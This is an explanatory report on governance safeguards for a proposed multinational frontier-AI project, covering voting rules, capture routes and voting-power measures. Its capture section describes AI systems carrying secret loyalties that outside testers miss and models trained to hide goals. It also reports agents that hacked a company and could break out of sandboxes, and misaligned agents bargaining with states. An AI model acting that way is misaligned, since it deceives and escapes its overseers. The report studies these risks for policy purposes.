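# Governance safeguards for a joint multinational AI project

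## What is a joint multinational AI project, and does one exist?

A joint multinational AI project is an organisation in which several governments together build or run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Writers also call it a consortium or a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Several want the project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, though they differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. No such project exists as of December 2026. Think tanks and independent researchers have drawn up plans, some of them detailed, but governments have so far gone no further than agreements about AI that others develop and one shared grant.

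The members of a joint AI project would together own a trained model, which consists of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Unlike a shared particle accelerator, a frontier model can be carried off, because it fits on a handful of disks. A thief or one of the members could take it.

### The defensive argument for pooling

One reason to build AI jointly is to defend against misaligned AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own and have come to pursue aims their makers never intended. Thousands of these agents could run from the same weights, so they would have much the same dispositions. They could also exchange messages faster than governments can, and no border or election would divide them. The roughly two hundred states facing them would each have their own secrets, a small share of the world's advanced chips and reasons not to tell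 other states about a break-in. Agents that met resistance in one country could move to a worse-defended one, or strike bargains with governments one at a time. On this argument, states should pool their compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI), their best researchers and their defensive AI, such as systems that find intruders and repair software, before they need them.

Events in 2026 made the first half of this easier to believe. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the worry is the moment "when AI agents, in numbers, break out of a sandbox" (a closed test environment). But the hack involved one company's agents and one target. Models from rival companies have far less in common, and even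 copies of a single model can pursue conflicting goals when their instructions differ.

The second half of the argument, which moves from pooled defence to pooled development, is weaker. States could share warnings, testing methods and defensive tools while each kept building or buying its own AI. The case for developing AI together also requires that only the best AI can defend against the best AI, and that the states in question cannot build it alone. The second premise is close to obvious for a mid-sized country but not for the United States, and much of the politics of these proposals follows from that difference.

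Other reasons for pooling don't depend on hostile agents acting in unison. Miles Brundage gives two in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay he wrote after leaving OpenAI. The first is that nobody yet knows how to keep very capable AI both safe and secure, and the people who are good at these things are spread across many organisations. The best security engineer therefore helps only one project, possibly not the leading one. The second is that companies nearly level with each other cannot slow down for safety without falling behind, whereas a single project with a long lead could, and would stay ahead of a reckless small competitor even if that competitor ignored safety altogether. This second reason holds only if the project really has a long lead, so it would not apply to a coalition that starts behind the leading companies.

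All of these are reasons to concentrate power, as their supporters know. Brundage lists someone "taking over" the project, and thereby possibly the world, among the worst outcomes. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argues in a note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that if AI begins to speed up its own improvement sharply enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government without anybody having planned it. Forethought concludes that a coalition of democracies should build AGI under openly interim arrangements, and that countries outside the coalition should receive large benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty. Even if AI does not improve that quickly, an organisation strong enough to protect its members from a hostile AI could also coerce them, and its founding agreement has to deal with that.

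### What "CERN for AI" can mean

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva. Brundage describes it as a group of countries that built expensive scientific instruments and manage them jointly. No member could easily afford its particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, alone. The comparison is attractive, and people now apply it to AI plans that have little in common. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, found overlapping and competing descriptions of such a body and no consistent opinion about its form, function or purpose. RAND reduced these descriptions to five concepts and proposed to assess each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that rates the pressure an enterprise faces from rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers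 and customers. This is a sensible way to assess whether a given version would be worth its cost, but it is less suited to assessing who would control the result.

A project's function matters most for control. A project could do shared research on AI in general, as CERN does for physics, or only safety research. It could be the sole permitted developer, building frontier AI while its members forbid everyone else to. Or it could run commercial infrastructure and sell a service worldwide, as a satellite network does. Someone who seized a laboratory that publishes its safety findings would gain little, but if a sole permitted developer fell into the wrong hands, nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist with.

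*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility as the sole permitted developer of advanced AI, under a treaty that powerful states such as the United States and China might champion. Signatories would make cloud-computing companies block any other training run above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), to be lowered over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Export controls on chips would support this moratorium. Researchers at the facility would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would pause if they could not. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results, which cost almost nothing to pass on. The paper acknowledges that wide membership would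 make the moratorium more effective but weaken security, so it proposes that many states join it and few take part in the most sensitive research. It does not address whether states would agree to the moratorium, which the rest of the plan depends on.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposes a European project with a different motive. *Building CERN for AI* is as much about Europe's weak technology sector as about safety. The institution would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and is modelled on ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Its programme directors would fund universities and firms on an open track, while in-house teams would do work that needs security or close collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a Member Representative Board, alongside two independent expert boards, one for the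 mission and one for decisions on scaling and deployment. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The institution would not ban others from developing AI, and CFG expects it to start with the foundations for pushing the frontier later rather than to push it from the first day.

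Brundage's version begins with a small coalition of companies and countries, and grows. The partners would first design secure chips and data centres together, then do joint safety research and agree on a plan for scaling, and only then build AI well beyond human level. Last, they would distribute distilled versions, smaller models that imitate the large one, around the world. Security comes first because partners who pool their most advanced methods before they can guard them will probably lose them to thieves. The project would be civilian and would over time become the leading developer by drawing other developers in, whereas MAGIC would outlaw them. Brundage offers this as one scenario and says he isn't sure it is the right plan. He thinks the lack of a detailed design holds back support more than anyone's interests do.

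Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned the first global satellite communications network. Its researchers thought CERN was the wrong precedent because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses, and Intelsat had shown that countries could jointly build something of commercial and strategic value. Under "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would lead and make day-to-day decisions. Other members would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and non-members would share broadly in the benefits. The model is attractive because it is feasible. The United States gives up little, the project avoids much of the bureaucracy of shared control, and the risk of catastrophe should still be lower than under a purely American project. How much lower depends on which decisions the allies vote on and whether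 their votes can change the outcome. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and does not currently plan to take it further.

### What governments had done by December 2026

In a joint multinational AI project, states own the same model weights and have to decide together what to do with them. This differs from coordination, in which states agree on rules for developers or tell each other what they have seen, but each keeps its own models. Voting rules therefore matter much more to a joint project than to a declaration.

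The nearest thing to joint building is LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for it. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (just over C$160 million), which together slightly exceed the announced total. According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing capacity in Canada. LawZero aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that gives evidence-based answers, has no goals of its own and could serve as a check on today's more autonomous models.

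Canada and Germany are jointly funding a safety laboratory, but whether that makes it a joint project depends on who runs it. The public evidence suggests that neither government does, though they could hold rights they have not publicised. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying that it is a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". Taken at its word, that promises that the funders will not steer it. Yet Solomon wanted AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of strengthening "our technological sovereignty". Those aims could conflict if Scientist AI works and the two governments disagree about who may use it. The grant is also small. At TVN24's exchange rate it is worth less than €190 million, well under one per cent of what CFG thinks a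 European project would need in three years.

Other international efforts are coordination rather than joint projects. On 9 November, a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six states signed (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit's *Government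 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes how the promises would be enforced as unclear.

In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a more permanent body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Solomon took the idea to his G7 counterparts and said the board would evaluate models before their release. By 3 December he was calling it urgent, but, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported, he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether governments had confirmed they would create it. The board would examine AI built by others rather than build its own.

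The agreements between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are narrower still. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, an American official, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a looser account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the dispute over advanced chips and export controls as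 unresolved. A promise about military decisions requires much less trust than sharing model weights, and a government that withholds its best chips from a rival is unlikely to share its best models.

By early December, no national government had publicly proposed building frontier AI jointly with others, though a private plan could exist. The closest official call came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who has asked for a CERN-like institution for AI that would pool Europe's resources. CFG wrote its blueprint in response. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That would spread access to AI without putting a frontier model under joint control. In November 2025, Bengio and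 other researchers urged mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes their warning that those who cannot build or train their own would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Bengio has also argued for a different design, a network of defensive laboratories in several countries. CERN itself announced a partnership with Mistral in October 2026 to train a model on particle-collision data, but this is a physics tool that a laboratory and a company will make, so it is not a "CERN for AI" in any of the senses above.

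The American position affects the four designs very unevenly. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. While that remains its position, MAGIC cannot enforce its ban in the country where several of the leading developers are based. "Intelsat for AGI" requires much less of Washington, but it still needs Washington to found it. The European plan and Brundage's growing coalition could start without the United States, but they would start behind the leading companies and so could offer their members only part of the protection claimed in the defensive argument.

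## How could such a project be captured or escape control?

Capture means that one state, company, faction or person gains control of a joint project for its own ends. A project can also slip out of its members' control without anyone planning it. There are five main routes:

1. A dominant member steers the project by legal means.
2. A member buys or pressures the votes of smaller members.
3. The secretariat (the permanent staff) or a contractor drifts from its mandate, because nobody else has the expertise to check its work.
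4. A leader or small group uses the AI itself to take power.
5. The members together dominate everyone outside.

Legal steering, vote buying and drift are ordinary failures of international organisations, and political scientists have studied them for decades. Using AI to take power would be new. Dominating outsiders is an old practice, but advanced AI could remove the means outsiders have used to resist it.

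### A dominant member steers by legal means

A state can control an organisation without breaking its rules or holding a majority of its votes. The best-studied example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which makes conditional loans to governments short of foreign currency. The United States has about 17 per cent of the votes, but the political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that it can control the Fund when it cares enough about the outcome. In his account, a powerful state has attractive alternatives to any organisation, such as acting alone or going to another forum, so it cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly. Other members want it to stay, so they tolerate informal privileges that the treaty does not mention.

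Stone described how this works in practice in a talk reported by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. Only the IMF's managing director can formally put a proposal to the executive board, where states cast weighted votes, but American officials often intervene before the director has proposed anything. When the board meets, most governments that dislike the proposal abstain rather than vote against the United States, which Stone calls a "norm of deference". The board is also a poor place to resist because around a hundred people attend, so nobody can negotiate in confidence, and most of them have no authority from their governments to decide. Stone thinks the board is weak on purpose, because a weak board and strong management leave the United States a back channel.

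This kind of influence is hard to see from outside. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), Stone used the Fund's own records of loan conditions and found that American influence limited the conditions, but only for borrowers that were both important to the United States and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. In ordinary cases the Fund had broad authority. Someone who watched it for several quiet years would correctly conclude that it mostly followed its own rules, but would learn little about who decides in a crisis. The most important decisions in a joint AI project, such as whether to train a far more capable model, would also be rare, and nobody could predict their outcomes from the routine ones.

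A dominant member can be limited by other large members and by the need to keep the organisation legitimate. Stone finds that where there are several large members, as in the European Union, they negotiate informal influence among themselves, so a project with three or four comparable members would be harder for one to steer. Legitimacy matters because each time a powerful state overrides the rules, other countries trust the organisation less and it becomes less useful. Stone thinks the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world this way. But the need for legitimacy only restrains a member that still needs the others. The IMF has to keep attracting lenders and borrowers. In a joint AI project, the partners' money, chips and researchers matter most before the model exists, and a member able to run the finished model alone would have less reason to keep them content.

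Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", which the United States would openly run, allies would have few votes and would depend largely on American managers for the information they need to cast them. A dominant member that also hosts the project could seize the data centres, though legal control is easier and provokes less resistance.

A dominant member may also face officials who refuse to cooperate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that its members destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. In 2000 the members reappointed him a year early, without opposition. Two years later the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of mismanagement and ill-judged initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the organisation, because its inspectors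 would then have gone there and weakened the American case for war.

In March 2002 the United States asked the organisation's executive council to declare no confidence in Bustani. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of all 41 council members and many abstained. The United States then obtained a special conference of all member states, where the motion needed only two thirds of those voting for or against. On 22 April, 48 states voted to remove Bustani, 7 voted to keep him and 43 abstained. The 48 were just under half of the states taking part but 87 per cent of the votes that counted. The United States paid more than a fifth of the budget, and the other members knew that this money was at risk while he stayed.

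International organisations generally have legal immunity in national courts, so Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many such bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, because officials whom governments can remove at will are not independent, and awarded him compensation. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and the ruling came too late to affect what the organisation did about Iraq. The director of an AI project who refused to release a model to a powerful member could be dismissed in the same way, and a favourable ruling a year later would not undo a release by the successor.

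### A member buys or pressures votes

The 43 abstentions might have reflected honest doubt, worry about the budget or private pressure, and the vote count does not show which. The United Nations Security Council allows a cleaner test of whether powerful states pay for votes. Five of its fifteen members are permanent. The other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so each of their votes is valuable for a period with known start and end dates.

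*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the American aid that developing countries received while on the council with what the same countries received at other times between 1946 and 2001. The comparison allows for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. American aid was 59 per cent higher during a term, an estimate that just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Development aid from UN agencies, recorded from 1960, was 8 per cent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

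The stronger evidence comes from comparing quiet years with important ones, because countries campaign for seats years ahead and can hardly arrange to serve during a crisis. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members received practically no extra American aid in the quietest years and nearly 170 per cent more in the busiest. The latter increase fell to about 110 per cent when Kuziemko and Werker also allowed for income per head, which removed over a quarter of their data. For a typical developing country, the extra aid from the United States came to about $16 million, or $45 million in an important year.

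Aid to countries elected to the UN Security Council was no higher than usual in the year before their election. It jumped in the year of the election and returned more or less to its old level soon after the term ended. This timing fits less well with some innocent explanations, such as that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs, or that countries win seats as they become better connected and would have received more aid anyway. In important years, aid from UN agencies followed the same pattern, rising by 53 per cent. The only agency with a clear effect of its own, at 63 per cent, was UNICEF, the children's fund, which Americans had run since 1947. Pressure can also take the form of punishment. The United States cut aid to Yemen when it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

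The IMF is another channel. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, counted the conditions in up to 314 IMF loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Programmes averaged about eight conditions, and temporary members of the Security Council received about two and a half fewer, or 30 per cent. The difference was clearest for steps a government must take before it gets any money and for targets it must meet to keep receiving it. The count doesn't measure how harsh each condition was, so the real favour might be larger or smaller than 30 per cent. Their earlier paper, *Global Horse Trading* (2008), found that council members were also more likely to be in an IMF programme.

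A government might reward other countries through an international organisation to hide the favour from its own voters. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses data on council members' votes from 1960 to 2015, argues that major powers give aid directly when voters at home approve of the recipient and through international organisations when they do not. A joint AI project could serve the same purpose. A member with influence over its management could reward a friendly vote with computing time, early access to a model or a research centre, and none of this would appear in that member's own budget.

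Nobody has shown that a particular payment bought a particular vote. Kuziemko and Werker point out that no one can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and that sponsors usually count likely votes before they put a resolution to a vote. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to an AI project, because the main results come from developing countries, and $45 million would mean little to the Netherlands or Japan. Richer members would be more open to pressure over things they cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips or an ally's military protection. The timing does carry over, since a member has most reason to buy votes just before the decisions that the voting rules exist to protect.

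### The staff or a contractor drifts from the mandate

Even governments that vote honestly rely on information from the project's staff. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) treats international organisations as bureaucracies with power of their own, which comes partly from looking impartial and partly from controlling expertise and information that governments lack. The habits that make a bureaucracy effective can also turn it against its purpose. Staff keep applying a rule after it stops serving the organisation's goal. They make small exceptions in hard cases until exceptions become normal practice. Specialists who rarely meet the people affected by their work come to judge it by their own professional standards.

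Barnett and Finnemore develop the argument with cases in a later book, *Rules for the World* (2004). Governments created the IMF to help countries through temporary shortages of foreign currency. In its economists' models, these shortages came from governments' domestic policies, so when a programme disappointed, the natural response was to set conditions on more of those policies. In the 1990s the UN refugee agency loosened its idea of what counted as a voluntary return, then helped to return Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma. Nobody needed to seize either organisation, and the staff could believe throughout that they were doing their jobs.

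These accounts are interpretations, and a reader persuaded by Stone might say that the IMF expanded because its main shareholders wanted it to. Both explanations can be right. Stone presents evidence that the Fund has broad authority in ordinary cases, which leaves plenty of room for drift, and the United States steps in only when it cares about the outcome.

A joint AI project would start with the same problem, and the gap in knowledge between its staff and member governments would be much wider. If the members asked whether a new model was safe to use, the staff would choose the tests, and AI systems would increasingly run them and write up the results. Experts sent by member governments would have no comparable model to check the answers against. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, that if a single project were far ahead of everyone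 else, no outside party would have the technical expertise to audit it, and its audits of itself would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might be compromised. Their concern is sabotage, but honest errors would be just as hard to find. If a company trained the models under contract, governments would depend on its engineers in the same way, and the company would have commercial reasons to play down problems.

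If members responded by controlling the secretariat more tightly, they would make it easier for the dominant member to push out another official like Bustani, because the independence that lets officials refuse improper orders also lets them ignore proper ones. Most of all, members need a way to learn what the staff are doing without being able to direct all of it, which depends on some members keeping their own technical expertise.

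### A leader or small group uses the AI to take power

Drift is gradual and usually unintended, whereas Davidson and colleagues describe coups, which are faster and deliberate. Their argument starts from why coups fail. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running, and many of them may refuse. In 1973, for example, senior officials of the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

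Advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. The report covers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and describes three ways it would raise the risk:

- Governments and armies could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. This need not look sinister when it happens. A head of state who is commander-in-chief has an apparently legitimate reason to ask that military robots follow his orders, and the makers may never settle what a robot should do when an order is illegal.
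- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else.
- A few people could have sole use of the strongest systems. They could hack military equipment, for example, or design and build weapons without needing workers who might report them.

Hidden loyalties are the least familiar of these, and Davidson and colleagues illustrate them with an invented American project. Its director has broad authority and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after that. Testers outside the project, whose own AI is weaker, do not detect the loyalty. The armed forces deploy drones and tanks that the project's AI helped to design, and when the director disagrees with the president, combat robots surround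 the White House.

A single hidden loyalty in a joint project's AI could affect several armies at once, because member states would probably get much of their military and administrative AI from the project they had paid for. Plotters would not need to control a whole army to stage a coup. The report gives the example of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967. Small forces can succeed if nobody else intervenes, and a plotter could prevent intervention by switching off the rest of the army's systems.

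No one has carried out a coup like this, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which shows that the basic idea works. But Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expect it to become easier when AI does most AI development, because fewer people would then be watching, though they accept that detection methods will also improve.

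The risk therefore depends heavily on whether one project gets far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. If that happens, an outside auditor four months behind could be badly outmatched. If progress is slower, rival developers and government testers could keep up well enough to catch a secret loyalty, and the risk would be much smaller. The long lead that Brundage wants for a joint project would also make this kind of takeover easier.

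Sharing control among governments should help, because a plotter inside the project would have to get past several of them. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives a deliberately simple model of this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that any one democratic leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2ⁿ. For four leaders that is 0.0016, or about one in 600.

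The multiplication assumes that leaders go wrong independently, and they might not. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared crisis, such as a war, in which each leader's chance of going along rises to 60 per cent, and that it is about 15.6 per cent the rest of the time, so that the average is still 20 per cent. The chance that all four go along is then about 1.3 per cent, some eight times higher than if they were independent. That is still far below 20 per cent, so having four governments in charge remains a real protection. But *n* counts only leaders who could actually stop the attempt. If one member runs the project through a back channel, or has bought off the others, *n* is one, however many governments are formally in charge.

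### The members together dominate everyone outside

Even if the members share control fairly and none of them is corrupt, the project could still endanger every other country. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that whoever builds AGI has to write a model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whom it should obey. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority, including the power to change the document. If the AI then improves itself fast enough, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. They suggest that the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building comparable AI. They call this speculative. It also assumes that the AI does what the board wants and that no competitor catches up within a few months.

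A consortium might be more dangerous to outsiders than a single country would be. If one country were ahead, others could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until it shared the model weights. A consortium would be stronger militarily, could include every country that matters to the chip industry, and would leave fewer powerful states outside to object. Each important country that joins therefore makes it harder for one leader to take over the project, but gives outsiders less bargaining power.

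Clubs of powerful states have had milder versions of this advantage before. Stone describes how the G7 countries held most of the IMF's shares and conducted most of the world's trade from the 1970s to the end of the 1990s, so when they agreed among themselves, they could usually get other bodies to agree too. That position weakened as China, India and Brazil grew, and the larger G20 took over much of the G7's role. A consortium that automated its economy first might grow so much faster than other countries that they could not catch up, or it might use its AI to stop them from doing so.

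MacAskill and Hadshar warn that excluded countries could respond to the prospect of a world government they have no part in by stealing the model weights, taking shortcuts on safety to build their own AI sooner, or attacking the project's facilities. The members might not intend to dominate anyone, but excluded governments would have to decide what to do before they could find out.

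## How much control does a share of the votes give?

The founding agreement of a joint AI project will probably fix each member's voting share, but that share is often a poor guide to the member's voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result. Suppose three countries hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a decision and none can pass one alone, so all three have equal voting power. If the shares shift slightly to 51, 47 and 2 per cent, the largest country decides everything and the other two have no voting power.

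### Four ways to allot votes

International organisations use so many voting rules that the law professor Eric Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, calls the variety bewildering. Most of these rules allot votes equally, by contribution, by use, or by a mixture of these.

CERN gives each member state one vote in its Council, regardless of how much the state pays. In 2022 Germany paid about 20 per cent of the budget and had one vote out of 23, or just over 4 per cent. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together paid nearly half and held 13 per cent of the votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so twelve small contributors could in theory outvote the countries that pay for most of the laboratory. In practice the Council seeks near-unanimity, and decisions about a physics laboratory rarely hurt a member badly.

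Equal votes would suit an AI project less well, because a small state's vote would count for as much as a large one's and would usually be cheaper to buy. Powerful countries also dislike equal votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep-ocean floor, because developing countries would not accept weighted votes. The survey is rough and relies partly on conversations with language models, and American senators have also had other objections to the treaty that created the Authority.

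The IMF allots votes mainly by quota, the sum each member commits to the Fund. Basic votes, which all members receive equally, make up 5.502 per cent of the total, according to the IMF. Each member has one more vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. A member cannot gain votes simply by paying more, because a formula based mostly on the size of each economy guides quotas, and changing them takes 85 per cent of the voting power. The United States has 16.49 per cent, so the other 190 members cannot change quotas without it. No other member can block a change alone. The countries of the European Union could if they voted together, but Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, with about 14 per cent between them, fall just short of the share needed.

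In the 1970s, as the American share of the votes fell towards 20 per cent, members of the International Monetary Fund raised the majority needed to amend its founding articles from 80 to 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto.

The United States can use this veto by doing nothing. In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to increase its resources and give more weight to countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) explains that key parts of the package needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the voting power. Congress did not approve the package for five years. It took effect in January 2016, by which time 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

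The next quota increase has been delayed in the same way. The governors approved it in 2023, but IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* reports that by 29 October 2025 only 132 members with 72.78 per cent of the quotas had consented, again short of the necessary 85. IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* records that the executive board moved the deadline to 15 November in May 2026. The American government had not announced any opposition. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, reported in April that the Treasury secretary still supported a strong Fund financed by quotas and that the Fund's managing director was optimistic about Congress. A joint AI project that needed one legislature's approval to tighten its safety rules could wait just as long, even if nobody in that country actively opposed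 the change.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, allotted votes by use. The satellites did not yet exist when governments signed the interim agreements in 1964, so negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the estimate also included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it more than half as others joined. In an AI project, members would have to agree on what counts as use, perhaps computing time or the number of requests to a model, and each would favour the measure that gave it more votes. Votes by use would also reward whichever member put the AI to work fastest, a poor incentive for a project that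 may need to slow down.

Mixed systems combine a count of states with some measure of size or money. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU and more than thirty countries buy and run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. In outline, the EU holds half of the votes there and the participating countries share the other half, equally for some decisions and in proportion to their contributions for others. Decisions generally need three quarters of the votes. The EU therefore needs the support of countries holding at least half of the national votes, and the countries cannot act without the EU even if they all agree.

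EuroHPC is a useful precedent because CFG recommends the same legal form, a Joint Undertaking under EU law, for its "CERN for AI". CFG also wants the member countries to keep ultimate control. If the project copied EuroHPC's voting rules, the European Commission, which votes for the Union, could block anything the countries wanted. The project could have different rules, since the EU would write a new regulation for it, but the legal form alone does not put the member countries in charge.

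### How to measure voting power

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published the best-known measure in 1965. He was studying local government boards, some of which gave each representative a number of votes that reflected their district's population. On one county board near New York City, a district with 21 of the 115 votes could never affect a result.

Banzhaf's method is to list every combination of members that could vote in favour of a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. Write ηᵢ for the number of combinations in which member *i* is decisive. Its Banzhaf index is that number as a share of all members' numbers added together:

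βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The indices of all members add up to 100 per cent, so they are easy to compare with voting shares.

The standard example is the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which six countries founded in 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission required 12 of the 17 votes.

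Belgium's two votes are decisive when the other supporters have 10 or 11 votes. The other supporters have 10 when they are two large countries and the Netherlands, and 11 when Luxembourg joins them. There are three possible pairs of large countries, so Belgium is decisive in six combinations. Each large country is decisive in ten.

| Member | Votes | Voting share | Combinations in which it is decisive | Banzhaf index |
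|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so they could never add up to 11. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power under this rule, although it had more votes per inhabitant than any other member. It lost less than this suggests, because the treaty required unanimity for many decisions in the early years. When a vote did not follow a Commission proposal, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four countries. Luxembourg could make the difference in those votes, because the three large members had 12 votes among them but still needed a fourth country.

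A member's voting power can also change when its number of votes does not, and can even rise when its share falls. When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined the European Communities in 1973, Luxembourg received 2 votes out of 58 and the threshold became 41. Its share fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but the four largest countries now had 10 votes each, so Luxembourg's 2 votes could bring their 40 past the threshold. An AI project that admits members in stages, or sells them votes, would change everyone's power each time, perhaps in ways that no existing member intended.

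The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, although allies usually vote together and some rivals almost never do. It also leaves out what happens before a vote, such as the private American interventions at the IMF that Stone describes. A Banzhaf index of 14.3 per cent is therefore a rough indication at best. An index of zero is much more reliable, because it means that the member's vote cannot change the result in any combination, whoever its allies are.

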